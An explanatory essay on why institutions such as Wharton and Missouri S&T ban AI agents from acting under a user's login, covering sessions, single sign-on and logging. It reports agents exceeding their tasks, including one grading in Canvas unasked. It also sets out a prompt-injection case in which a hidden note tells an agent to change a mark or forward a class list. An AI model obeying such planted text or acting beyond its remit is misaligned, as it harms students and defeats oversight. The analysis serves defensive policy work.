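# Why some institutions ban AI agents that act under a user's own login

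## How an AI agent comes to act under a person's login

Several universities, companies and state bodies have restricted AI agents in their systems. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as clicking, sending or editing, to reach a goal set by a person. In February 2026 Mid Sweden University prohibited ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Dia, three web browsers with a built-in agent, and explained the decision in *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026). In March Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and works with their files and accounts. The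 University of Helsinki (2026) barred it and similar programs from centrally managed devices as of 7 May. At Meta, an executive told a team that they could be fired for installing OpenClaw on ordinary work laptops, the games site Attack of the Fanboy reported. *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, has the broadest wording, recommending a rule against any agent using a person's login session.

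The reasons these institutions give include data protection, security and unpredictability. Many of these concerns arise because an agent working through a person's account can do whatever that person can do there, and the system has no reliable way to tell that an agent is present.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

Vendors use the word "agent" for a great many things. Jisc's *An Agentic AI Primer*, written for the British universities and colleges that Jisc serves, offers a usable test. A tool counts as agentic if it

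- receives a goal, where older software needed step-by-step instructions;
- plans a sequence of actions towards that goal;
- uses tools or enters other systems along the way;
- observes the results and adjusts;
- keeps going over many steps, beyond a single prompt and reply.

Jisc compresses this into a cycle of think, act and observe, which the tool repeats until it reaches the goal or gets stuck.

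A chatbot fails most of the test because it takes a question, returns text and stops, leaving any action to the reader. Fixed automation does act, but it follows steps that somebody set beforehand. Jisc's example is a workflow in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that extracts the text from a photographed invoice, then enters it into a finance system or flags it for review. The workflow uses AI to read the invoice, but a finance department could list in advance everything the workflow might do, which nobody can do for an agent.

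*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, explains why consent is less clear when a person acts through an agent. When a person presses a button or submits a form, the click is a clear and auditable sign of what they intended. An instruction to an agent may be a loose sentence, a scanned page or a forwarded email thread, and the agent has to work out from it how much the person has authorised.

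Suppose a lecturer has the marks for eighty essays in a spreadsheet, and the university's marks system has a web page for the course with a row for each student. The lecturer tells an agent to enter the marks from the spreadsheet and gives no other instructions. The agent decides as it works which column holds the final mark, how to match the spreadsheet's names to the page's rows, and what to do about a student who appears in only one of the lists.

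### What happens at sign-in

The lecturer began the day by signing in with credentials, which prove to a system who is asking for access. These were a password and then a second factor, such as a prompt on a phone or a physical security key, so that a thief with only the password can't sign in. For most of the systems the lecturer will use that day, this is the only time anything checks for the person.

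MDN's *Session management* explains that HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, is stateless, meaning it has no built-in way to connect one request with the next. On its own, HTTP would force a site to ask for the password at every click, so the server uses a workaround to keep the user logged in.

1. Once the lecturer has signed in, it generates a long random string, the session ID, and records which account the string belongs to.
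2. It sends a copy to the browser, which usually keeps it in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns to the site that set it.
3. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, without the lecturer doing anything.
4. The server looks up the string, finds the lecturer's account and what that account may do, and carries out the request.

This works for as long as the login session lasts. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's rules on digital identity, states that a session continues based on possession of the session secret. The secret must be random and at least 64 bits long, which makes guessing it impractical. But the server checks only for possession of the secret, so it can't distinguish the lecturer from anything else that sends it.

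This was a deliberate compromise. NIST reasons that people who have to authenticate repeatedly look for shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the check. It also requires time limits on the whole session and on inactivity, in case a user walks away from an open session. Agents weaken the inactivity limit. MDN describes inactivity as a period in which the client sends no requests, but an agent working in the browser sends many. The session can therefore stay open while the lecturer is at lunch, until the overall limit runs out.

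Single sign-on, in which one sign-in opens many of an institution's systems, extends what an agent can reach through a user's session. The marks system, which never handles the lecturer's password, sends the browser to a central service, the identity provider, which checks the credentials and returns a statement that this person has signed in. The marks system accepts the statement and opens its own session. Email, the staff directory and the expenses system can each do the same later, often with no new password prompt, because the central session is still running. NIST notes that all these sessions start and end independently, and that when one expires, the identity provider may be able to confirm the user's identity again without prompting the user. An agent in the lecturer's browser could therefore open systems that the lecturer has not used for weeks. Wharton gives its personnel software,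 Workday, as an exception. Workday requires a fresh authentication even inside a single sign-on session, so an agent cannot enter it without the user's help.

### How the agent gets in

An AI browser can read and operate any page the user has signed in to, and other agents control the mouse and keyboard of the whole computer. Jisc reports that most current tools hand control back when a site asks for a login, then resume once the person has signed in. This offers some protection, because the person decides to let the agent into that site and doesn't have to reveal the password. But the agent can then use the open session, which gives it about the same access as the password would until the session ends.

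MDN describes the same thing with malicious code. A website can prevent scripts running in the page from reading its session cookie, but a hostile script can still send requests from the user's browser, and the browser will attach the cookie to them. An agent can likewise act under the user's login without needing to know the cookie's value.

Users don't always decide to give an agent this kind of access. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent to find the cause of a stray scrollbar in some software, then stepping away. Willison returned to see the agent open a window in the machine's regular Firefox and navigate to the faulty dialog, though nobody had told it to use a browser. The task was harmless, but a person's everyday browser also holds their open sessions.

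The lecturer could instead give the agent the password or a token, which is a string that software presents in place of a password. Jisc calls it risky to let an agent log in on the user's behalf and advises against it for now. A second factor offers some protection, unless the lecturer gets used to approving the phone prompt whenever the agent triggers it. An agent with a working token can also return to the account while the lecturer is away. NIST warns that an access token can remain valid long after the user has left, and forbids services to treat the presence of a token alone as a sign that the user is there.

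**Through an interface made for agents.** A service can also offer a separate interface for agents, which exposes a defined set of data and actions. The leading standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The marks system might offer a single action, setting a mark, for one course and for one hour. An agent using this interface could not read the lecturer's email, because the interface would give no access to it. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which says that a user or program should get only the access its task needs.

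MCP alone does not solve the problem. South recounts that its original design had no authentication and that its developers added it after complaints from the community. Services also often log a call that an agent makes for a user exactly as they log the user's own calls, so South argues for tokens that identify both the user and the agent. Even if a service limits what agents can do through its software interface, an agent can bypass those limits by clicking through the visible page as a person would.

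When an agent operates the lecturer's browser or signs in with the lecturer's password, it works inside the lecturer's session, and the systems it uses cannot distinguish the agent from the lecturer. This can be called a borrowed login.

### Eighty marks, from three sides

Suppose the lecturer uses an AI browser on an office laptop.

| Stage | What the lecturer sees | What the agent does | What the marks server receives |
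|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | A password box and a phone prompt | Waits | The identity provider's statement that the lecturer has signed in |
| Instruction | A text box beside the page | Reads the spreadsheet and forms a plan | Nothing |
| Opening the course | The list of students loads | Goes to the page and reads the rows | A request for the page, with the lecturer's session ID |
| Entering a mark | A number appears in a box (if the lecturer is still watching) | Matches a name to a row, types 64, presses save, checks the result | A student number, the value 64 and the same session ID |
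| Finish | A message that all eighty marks are in | Stops | Nothing further |

When the agent sets a mark to 64, the server receives the same request as if the lecturer had typed the number. The request has no field for whether the lecturer or the agent entered it. The server checks that the session is active and that the account may edit this course, then stores the mark. Its audit log, which records what each account did and when, gains eighty entries under the lecturer's name.

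Besides the session ID, an administrator can check the network address a request comes from, the browser's description of itself, and the timing of requests. If the agent ran on its vendor's virtual computer, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, the address would look unfamiliar, and eighty saves at perfectly even intervals would look odd from any address. Wharton thinks these signals are worth collecting but expects them to catch only part of the traffic, because agents like OpenClaw can use the person's own browser and address, and many agents imitate human behaviour. Jisc believes detection is rarely possible. University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells staff to assume that an agent is acting as them whenever it uses their account. Vermont means this as a rule about responsibility, but it is also technically accurate, since the server receives the agent's requests under the user's login.

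### Honest error

Suppose the spreadsheet has one column for raw marks and another for marks after late penalties, and the agent picks the wrong one. The marks system accepts all eighty because every value lies between 0 and 100. The agent might also swap two students who share a surname and an initial. A tired lecturer or a chatbot could make either mistake, but the chatbot's wrong answer would stay on the screen until somebody acted on it. *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory from the University of Kansas, draws the same contrast and includes changed grades among its examples. It warns that an agent may carry out a mistake before anyone can intervene.

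An agent can also go beyond the task. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* mentions a case in which the Comet browser reportedly logged in to Canvas, a widely used online teaching platform, and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. The account is second-hand and short on detail, but it is consistent with how agents work, since they choose their own steps to get from a vague goal to a finished task. Polk Wagner, in working guidelines for law faculty at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that agents often take a series of steps without the user approving each one, so the user has to set the limits before starting. A lecturer's login does not set those limits, because it lets the agent do everything the lecturer may do.

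### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The other kind of failure requires an adversary. Suppose the spreadsheet has a comments column where the lecturer has pasted the note each student handed in with the essay. One student has ended their note with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to record a mark of 85. The lecturer cannot see this line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the file and may treat it as part of its instructions. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly takes text in a page, message or file as an instruction. The student could also have instructed the agent to open the lecturer's email and forward the class list to an outside address, and single sign-on would probably have allowed it.

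The student's own account cannot write marks, so to enter the 85 the student had to find and steer something that could. Computer security calls this arrangement a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing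 records.

No one had broken in, and each part of the system had done what its designers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Patching the rules made them worse, and Hardy's conditions for opening a file had reached fourteen logical operators at last count. Hardy's solution was to give programs capabilities instead of file names. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

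The agent in the lecturer's browser is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it reads the student's words while holding the lecturer's authority. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a slot reserved for the customer's input, and the confusion was over whose permission applied. But a large language model, the kind of system that drives these agents, has no such slot, which leaves the agent worse off. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and just predicts what comes next in a run of text.

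That title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers cured that problem by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that prevents it from ever interpreting them as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent cure. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to favour the user's instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted, and Jisc also sees improvement here. But David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the advice that follows is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can reach, with safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement.

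David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while reading that party's text. An agent reading a student's note could then do only what the student can do, which might be to look up one mark. The university cannot enforce this rule on a borrowed login, because its servers give the session the lecturer's full rights from the first request to the last. Any restriction has to happen inside the agent's own software, which the vendor controls. Hardy's remedy, by contrast, would limit the agent's access to one column of one course.

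### What agents can do in late 2026

Jisc's primer of January 2026 described agents as frustrating because they would almost complete a task and then fail at a critical point. People keep watching an agent that gives up on the ninth student, because they cannot rely on it. Jisc's description dated quickly. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described models that had done much harder work than copying eighty numbers into a web page. They had helped the company's engineers through software migrations the engineers could not otherwise have managed, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

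Better models should pick the wrong column less often, but it is harder to say whether they make it safer overall for an agent to use a person's login. A lecturer who has seen an agent get the marks right five times will probably not watch the sixth, and may let it handle the feedback emails as well. Prompt injection also does not depend on the agent being clumsy. If an agent follows the hidden line in the student's note, a more capable one will be better at carrying it out.

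## Wharton's rule against agents using a person's login session

Wharton's Information Security Office has published the fullest case for keeping agents out of a person's login session. The office assumes that Penn has not banned agents and that somebody will have to restrict them. Its central recommendation is a university policy that lets people use agents only through mechanisms "explicitly intended and documented" for that purpose. Under the draft wording, a PennKey session is not such a mechanism, and agents may not use one. PennKey is the sign-in that students, faculty and staff use across Penn's systems.

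### Penn has not adopted the rule

Wharton sorts its security documents into policies, which set expectations; standards, which set minimum requirements; and guidelines, which recommend practices. Wharton's *Policies, Standards, and Guidelines*, last modified on 7 October 2026, lists the agent document under guidelines, alongside advice on travel and Slack. The ban in that document is therefore a recommendation that someone else would have to enact.

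Wharton prefers a university-wide rule because a PennKey gives access to systems across Penn, although the office could have asked Wharton to write a standard for its own people instead. The rule could go in the acceptable use policy, which people must accept to get a computer account. Wharton drafted two versions. One states the ban outright, and the other requires users to follow separate guidelines that contain the ban, so that Penn could revise the details without amending the policy.

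Penn appears to have taken up neither. Penn's *Policy on Acceptable Use of Electronic Resources* (1997) does not mention AI agents. The Provost can amend it and the vice president for computing can publish rules interpreting it, but both must consult a University Council committee and publish the text in the university's Almanac, first for comment and then as final. The Almanac's *Policies*, a list of notices running to March 2026, has nothing on agents. Penn's *IT Governance* describes another process, which involves an IT Policy Committee and a 30-day review. The change under review there concerned passwords and keys, including those that automated programs store. Penn has scheduled that change for 1 September 2027, and it does not mention AI agents either. Penn's *AI guidance* applies to the whole university but does not cover agents or PennKey sessions, and it carries a warning not to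 view it as a final policy.

Some existing rules come close to banning agents from acting under a person's login. Penn forbids people to let others use their accounts, and the University of Missouri interprets a similar rule as covering agents. Wharton's *Generative AI* requires a review before anyone connects an AI service to a university system, though it is unclear whether an agent clicking through a web page counts as a connection. In its stricter August 2026 guidance on coding assistants, Wharton tells users never to expose cookies to these tools and not to use them in student systems. A lecturer who had a coding assistant enter marks into the marks system would already violate that guidance.

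The advice differs elsewhere at Penn. Wagner's guidelines for the law faculty permit agents and recommend leaving approval prompts on for each action. They don't cover PennKey sessions.

### Augmenting a user and imitating one

Wharton's guidelines distinguish an agent that augments the person who authorised it from one that imitates that person. They explain this only briefly, but the rest of the text makes the meaning fairly clear. An agent that augments a lecturer reaches the marks system through a route built for agents, usually an MCP interface, so the system can tell that the request comes from software acting on the lecturer's behalf. An agent that imitates the lecturer uses the lecturer's own login. Both agents may enter the same eighty marks in the same eighty rows.

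The proposed rule applies however capable the agent is and however closely someone watches it. Wharton treats those matters separately, using "agency" for the range of actions a system may take and "autonomy" for how far it decides without a person. An agent with very little of either still imitates the lecturer if it works through the lecturer's session. A lecturer who approved every click would therefore still break the rule, although some universities allow agents on that condition.

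Wharton considers agents that imitate users a danger to the users as well as to its systems. It says an unapproved agent "makes a bad actor of a legitimate user, often inadvertently." For example, a lecturer who only wants help with data entry lets an unknown program use a trusted university account.

### The oversight argument

Wharton does not set out its reasoning step by step. With some additions, it comes to this:

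1. The account holder answers for what the account does.
2. That is fair and useful only if the holder could know about the act and control it, and if records show who did it.
3. An agent inside the holder's session undermines the holder's knowledge and control, and it undermines the records.
4. The institution cannot reliably detect such an agent from outside.
5. So the institution should close the session to agents until they have a route on which it can tell them from people.

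Wharton explicitly states that users answer for their agents and that detection fails. The conclusion is Wharton's recommended policy, but "until" is slightly too strong, since Wharton says only that the guidance may change as controls mature.

The principle about fairness goes beyond what Wharton says. Wharton's closest argument is that because users are accountable, they must know that an agent may act for them and must consent to what it can do. The claim that a session undermines control and records also goes partly beyond what Wharton says. It follows from the office's demands for limited permissions and separate logs, since an ordinary session provides neither.

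### Whether the account holder should answer

Penn already makes everyone who uses its systems personally responsible for using them appropriately, but that rule doesn't by itself require a ban on agents. The University of Vermont has a similar rule, yet it allows agents and tells users to review the work before, during and after.

Wharton bases its accountability rule partly on law. It quotes a passage on electronic agents but wrongly attributes it to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that Pennsylvania enacted in 1999 and nearly every other state has also adopted. The passage comes from a federal statute, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 (15 U.S.C. 7001(h)).

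The passage does not support the rule, which is a bigger problem than the wrong name. It provides that a contract or record does not lose its legal force solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Wharton takes this to mean that users are accountable for any action an agent takes on their behalf. But E-SIGN protects the contract only after somebody establishes, under other law, that the agent's act counts as the person's act.

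Two sections of the real UETA are closer to the point:

- **Section 9** attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. The official comment treats an electronic agent as its user's tool, so that what the tool does counts as the user's act.
- **Section 14** upholds contracts that electronic agents make with each other, even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did.

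Section 9 would give Wharton most of what it wants for the eighty marks, because the lecturer started the agent and used it as a tool. It is less clear how the section applies to the mark of 85 that a student obtained by hiding an instruction in a note, because the sign-in proves that the lecturer opened the session but not that the lecturer caused that entry.

Both statutes also deal with transactions between parties, and a lecturer filling in an employer's database is not making a contract with anyone. At most, Wharton can use the statutes as an analogy. But it can base its accountability rule on Penn's own policy, so the legal mistake does not invalidate the argument.

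### Whether the holder must know and control the act

Section 14 counts against the claim that accountability requires knowledge, because it binds people to deals that no human looked at. Similarly, other law may require an employer to pay for damage that a careless driver causes on a delivery round, even though the employer was nowhere near the van. One justification is that whoever benefits from sending out the driver should pay for the damage, and will then choose drivers more carefully.

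The same reasoning applies to the lecturer, who did control the decision to start the agent. It seems fair to make the lecturer correct the marks and apologise to the students, but much less fair to discipline the lecturer for an entry nobody could have foreseen. Penn's penalties for misusing its systems go as far as dismissal and expulsion. So the fairness principle is sound for blame and punishment but too strong as a general rule about who should put things right.

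Even if the lecturer is responsible for the marks either way, the university needs to know whether the lecturer or an agent entered them, because that determines how far to look for other errors. A lecturer who misread a row has probably made one mistake, while an agent that chose the wrong column has made it eighty times and may have done the same in a colleague's course. Without separate records, a lecturer who raised a friend's mark on purpose could also blame an agent, and nobody could show otherwise.

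### Control inside a session, and the data an agent may receive

A lecturer who reads and approves each save knows what the agent is doing, so the claim that a session undermines knowledge and control is mostly false in that case, at least until the lecturer starts approving saves without reading them. Wharton wants every agent to tell the user what it will do and get the user's acceptance before acting. It also considers oversight insufficient when the agent decides which actions need approval, unless somebody has explicitly accepted the risk. An agent could meet both conditions while working in the lecturer's browser.

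It could not satisfy another of Wharton's requirements, that users be able to limit what an agent may reach and for how long. The office's rules on data show why it wants those limits. Penn grades data by the harm that exposure would cause. Low-risk data is generally public, the exposure of moderate-risk data would do mild harm, and high-risk data is data whose exposure could do significant harm or would oblige Penn to notify the government or the people affected. Wharton treats moderate data separately if it identifies people or falls under FERPA, the federal law on student records. Wharton then specifies which agents may receive which data through a system's MCP interface:

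| Agent account | Low | Moderate | Moderate, with personal or student data | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected by a Penn contract | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, with a caveat | Prohibited |
| Protected, and retains no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

Retention is a concern because an agent's chat history could keep a student's record after the original system has deleted it. Wharton would relax the prohibition if Penn turned out not to need the ability to erase people's data on request, which European and Californian privacy laws can require.

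Student marks fall under FERPA, so the lecturer could use only a protected agent that retains nothing. Wharton bars all agents from high-risk data, even an agent working for a payroll officer who routinely handles Social Security numbers. An agent therefore has narrower rights than its user. An interface for agents can enforce this limit by leaving out the Social Security numbers, but an agent using the payroll officer's login has the officer's full rights, even if the officer watches every step.

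### Tracing a request through the logs

Wharton's answer to the problem of records is to trace each request from end to end. The agent system, the MCP interface and the destination system (whatever holds the data, such as Canvas) would each log their part, and the logs would go to one central store. The guidelines illustrate this with three requests:

| | Agent system | MCP interface | Destination | Conclusion |
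|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | Logged | Logged | Logged | Valid |
| Request 2 | No entry | Logged | Logged | Unapproved agent |
| Request 3 | No entry | No entry | Logged | Unapproved agent |

Request 1 came from an agent that Penn manages, and the logs match. Request 2 came through the interface from an agent that Penn has no record of, perhaps one in a lecturer's personal ChatGPT account. Wharton would have users declare that they are connecting from the Penn-managed version, and the missing log entry would show that a declaration was false or careless.

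The method fails for Request 3, which has the pattern of a borrowed login, because a lecturer who types a mark by hand also leaves an entry only at the destination. If security staff treated every such entry as an unapproved agent, they would have to investigate the entire faculty. They could reach Wharton's conclusion only if they already knew that an agent made the request.

Tracing therefore works only on requests that a system already recognises as an agent's. An agent that works through someone's session can't be traced this way, which is a reason to want agents on the approved route. But logging requests doesn't prevent an agent from using a person's session instead.

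Besides identifying agents, tracing on the approved route could let staff compare what a user authorised with what the agent did. If a lecturer asked an agent to enter marks in a course and it then requested the class list to send to an outside address, the mismatch would suggest a hidden instruction. This comparison requires a record of what people ask their agents to do, and Wharton concedes that, to respect privacy, it may have to record only that a request took place. Someone also has to read the logs. For an agent in Wharton's ChatGPT that used Canvas, one team would need access to the logs of ChatGPT, the interface and Canvas, and the office expects this to limit how many systems it can connect.

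### The limits of detection

If the logs can't reveal a borrowed login, something else might. Wharton goes through the candidates and trusts none of them fully.

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Administrators had little reason to set one up for pages behind a login because robots did not normally sign in, but Wharton points out that agents have changed this. A firewall can block known agents, but once the school allows an agent through for one approved use, unapproved uses of the same agent can get through too. A well-behaved agent should refuse to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to keep out bots, but some agents solve it anyway.

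Wharton thinks the best way to detect agents that have got past all other defences is to analyse how a visitor behaves on the page. The school doesn't generally offer this today, and the office would consider it only for the most sensitive data. The office compares an agent on the user's own machine to a malicious insider who does only some things that look suspicious. It believes agents are probably already using its systems.

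These limits apply to what can be detected from a server. A university has more information about a laptop it manages. Security software on the laptop can block known agent programs, and a server can reject any device without a school certificate. Wharton suggests both measures for systems that hold personal or student data. The claim that an institution cannot detect agents from outside is well supported for servers, but it matters much less where the institution also controls the computer.

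### Students' own devices

That control covers only the devices the school manages, which generally belong to faculty and staff. Students bring their own laptops, and they need Canvas, which holds student records. Wharton admits that its recommendations would let students log in from those laptops, where nothing prevents an agent from running, and that such systems "will likely have to allow access." The same gap exists for staff who use personal devices and for people who handle Wharton's data on machines it doesn't manage.

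Wharton proposes pressing vendors for firewalls and better logs, and making clear that using an agent in a PennKey session is inappropriate and will have consequences if anyone identifies it. For students, the proposal relies mainly on this rule. Each student account poses less risk because it can't be used to enter course marks. But there are many student accounts, and each may show information about other students, such as their names and what they write in class discussions.

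### Whether the ban follows

The university can't detect every breach of this rule, but the same is true of its ban on sharing passwords. Such rules work mainly on people who would comply if they knew what to do. Wharton doubts that a typical user, even with training, can judge which controls are adequate across several systems, and "keep agents out of your PennKey session" is much easier to follow than a list of conditions. The rule also simplifies the response when someone does find an agent. At a minimum, the user would lose access to the system concerned until the university had worked out a remedy, and nobody would first have to prove harm.

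The rule could also make problems harder to find. A lecturer who discovers that an agent has entered eighty wrong marks has a reason to hide the agent's involvement if admitting to using it means losing access to the marks system. Wharton hopes to avoid this by offering what it calls a "virtuous path", an approved way to do the work people want agents for.

Little of that approved route seems to exist. The guidelines mention an MCP interface for Canvas only as a hypothetical. As of 31 July 2026, Wharton's guide to AI tools listed ChatGPT's agent as not enabled and approved the coding agents Codex and Claude Code for code only. System owners don't have to build an interface unless they want to give agents access, so an approved route could take a long time to arrive.

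The argument makes a good case for keeping agents out of sessions that can reach student records or high-risk data, but a weaker one for keeping them out of every session. If the lecturer watches an agent book a seminar room, the lecturer keeps control, and a wrong booking is easy to undo. Wharton could reply that single sign-on would let the agent reach the marks system from the same session. That reply is strong where one sign-in opens everything, but much weaker where sensitive systems require a fresh sign-in. Wharton suggests considering a fresh sign-in for personal and student data and would require one for high-risk data.

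The office also said that its assessment did not consider how useful agents are. Penn would have to weigh that usefulness before turning the recommendation into policy, including for people who would lose more than a little convenience under a ban, such as a lecturer whose disability makes it hard to use a mouse and keyboard. The proposed wording makes no exception for them.

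## A University of Missouri rule that treats agents as account sharing

Penn could try to keep agents out of PennKey sessions without a new policy by ruling that its ban on letting others use an account also covers agents. A University of Missouri campus did roughly that in May 2026. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* tells employees to be as cautious with a tool that can take actions as they would be when "giving access to another person—or system—acting on your behalf." It adds that giving such access is "against the Acceptable Usage Policy."

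### One campus's guidance

The guidance has a university system web address, but it sits in the support portal of Missouri S&T, the campus in Rolla, so it is that campus's IT advice and does not bind the others. It covers faculty, staff and affiliates, but not students. The system's own guidance for teaching staff, *AI Agents*, is milder. Its advice is to consult IT before using an agent with a university account and to keep unapproved agents out of Canvas.

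How strict Missouri S&T's guidance is depends on which part of it a lecturer reads:

- The guidelines for use tell staff not to enable agentic features unless the institution has explicitly approved them.
- "Using Agentic AI" appears without exceptions in a list headed "Prohibited or High-Risk Use", and nothing in the list shows which items are prohibited and which are only risky.
- The closing takeaway treats giving an agent access as a breach of policy.
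- The sentence after that tells staff to use agentic features with "extreme caution" until the institution approves them, which implies that they may use them.

The guidance makes most sense as a ban on agents until someone approves them. The advice to review each action and limit an agent's access would then apply to approved agents. But a lecturer would struggle to tell what the university has approved. The list of approved tools includes ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which can both act as agents, but it is unclear whether the approval covers that use. Missouri S&T also requires its IT compliance staff to approve each use of software, so permission to draft letters with ChatGPT presumably does not cover entering marks with it. This ambiguity matters because violating the guidance can lead to disciplinary action.

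The guidance rests on the University of Missouri System's *110.005 Acceptable Use Policy* (2000), last amended in 2009, which has no clause on lending an account or on software that acts for its user. Its closest provision requires users to protect their user ID, password and system "from unauthorized use". The Kansas City campus reads this duty as a ban on sharing, and UMKC's *Computer Usage Policy* lists "Sharing SSO or password" as an example of a violation. Missouri S&T also counts an agent as someone the user has shared the account with. Missouri S&T's own *University of Missouri System Acceptable Use Policy* leaves room for this reading by holding everyone who activates an account to the "broadest interpretation" of the system's rules.

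Bans on account sharing make sense only if the university alone can decide who uses an account. If so, a lecturer's permission would not be enough to authorise an agent, just as it would not be enough for a colleague who borrowed the lecturer's password. The agent would also need the university's approval. This is a better basis for Missouri S&T's rule than the comparison with another person. It also explains why approval would end the violation, since an approved agent would still be somebody else.

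### Whether software counts as "anyone"

Many universities forbid sharing login details, so their IT departments could use Missouri S&T's argument too. How well it would work depends on how each university's rule is worded.

Treating agents as account sharing would work badly at the University of Oregon. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), enacted on 29 June, forbids sharing passwords or tokens "with another person", and all its examples are human (IT staff, supervisors, family and friends). The drafters had considered AI, because the policy defines it and, in a different clause, forbids people to use assistants such as Copilot to look for data they have no justification for seeking, but they did not add agents to the sharing clause. An agent might still violate Oregon's ban on processing university data in systems that fail its security requirements, but that depends on where the agent sends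 the data, not on account sharing.

The University of Connecticut's *Acceptable Use, Information Technology* (2026) forbids people to share any security credential "with ANYONE" or let "anyone else" use their accounts. In ordinary English, "anyone" means a person. The ban on letting others use an account is more useful against a borrowed login, because it covers using the account as well as holding the password. UConn also allows only authorised software on its own machines, a rule that covers an agent on an office laptop whether or not the agent counts as "anyone".

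Northeastern University's *Policy on Appropriate Use of Computer and Network Resources* is closer to what Missouri S&T needs. It makes users responsible for everything done under their ID and requires them to take precautions against use by "unauthorized persons/entities". An entity need not be human, although the drafters may have been thinking of companies.

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) is the only one of the four to address agents directly. RPI's *Protect Your Credentials from Agentic AI* tells people never to enter their institute credentials into AI tools without its IT division's approval. It cites a policy against sharing them with "unauthorized systems or individuals", which plainly includes software. But the rule concerns credentials that a tool receives and might store or reuse. It does not cover a borrowed login, because the lecturer signs in personally and never enters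 a password into an AI tool.

Applying these clauses to all software would cover far too much. A password manager stores the lecturer's passwords and fills them in, and a mail program keeps a token and collects messages all night. Both act on the lecturer's behalf, but it would be strange to call either one account sharing. Wharton defines agentic AI as machine learning that takes "some meaningful action" for a user, which excludes a simple mail program because it uses no machine learning. That exclusion is right, but the definition doesn't fully explain why, since sending an email is also a meaningful action.

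A better explanation is that the lecturer decides what the mail program does. It sends the message the lecturer wrote to the address the lecturer chose. If a message arrives asking for the class list, the program displays the message, whereas an agent reading it might send the list. A colleague using the lecturer's password could also make choices the lecturer did not expect, or be tricked by a stranger into sending the list. In these respects an agent is more like another person than a mail program, so Missouri S&T's comparison is better than it first looks.

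The comparison with account sharing is weaker when applied to the reasons universities ban sharing. The University of Oregon's *Acceptable Use of Computing Resources Policy* connects its ban with managing access to limited computing resources. An agent working for someone entitled to an account doesn't let an outsider use up those resources. Bans on sharing also help universities identify who did something, since two colleagues with one password can each blame the other. An agent makes it similarly hard to tell from the log who acted, but it can't be disciplined, so the lecturer is still the only account user who can answer for the marks.

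Comparing an agent to a person sharing the account could obscure who is responsible if taken too literally. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that rules which treat agents as entities that decide or understand shift accountability to a subject that does not exist. It proposes placing responsibility entirely on the humans who configure an agent's limits, and relying on records captured by the surrounding systems instead of the agent's own account of its reasons. Missouri S&T avoids the shift in accountability because it holds faculty and staff fully responsible for work they produce with AI. Its comparison is safe as advice about how careful to be, but would be misleading if used to determine who did what.

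### Why Missouri S&T prohibits and Vermont permits

Missouri S&T's two ideas, that using an agent is account sharing and that the agent's acts are the user's own, do not fit together easily. It is hard to see how a lecturer has shared an account unless the agent is like another person, and in that case the agent's acts are not entirely the lecturer's own. The University of Vermont uses only the second idea. It tells people to treat an agent's actions as their own and lets them use approved agents, provided they limit and review the work.

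Treating an agent's acts as the user's own therefore doesn't settle whether to ban agents or allow them. Employers hold staff responsible for what they spend on company credit cards, but still issue the cards because they expect staff to control their spending. An employer who doubted that would not issue them.

Missouri S&T and Vermont also disagree about supervision. Missouri S&T warns that agents may act with minimal review, data may move between platforms where the user can't see it, and errors may take effect before anyone catches them. Vermont recognises much the same risks but thinks users can manage them by setting limits and approving the important steps. The case for a ban therefore also depends on the claim that ordinary users cannot supervise an agent well enough to answer for it, or at least that the university should not assume they can until it has checked the tool.

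Neither university offers evidence about how well people supervise agents. Missouri S&T's premise, like Wharton's proposed rule, is easier to accept when an agent enters eighty marks unwatched than when it adds one calendar entry that the lecturer reads first. The two universities' policies also differ less in practice than the words "prohibit" and "permit" suggest, since Vermont requires approved tools and Missouri S&T can approve them. They disagree mainly about what people may do in the meantime.

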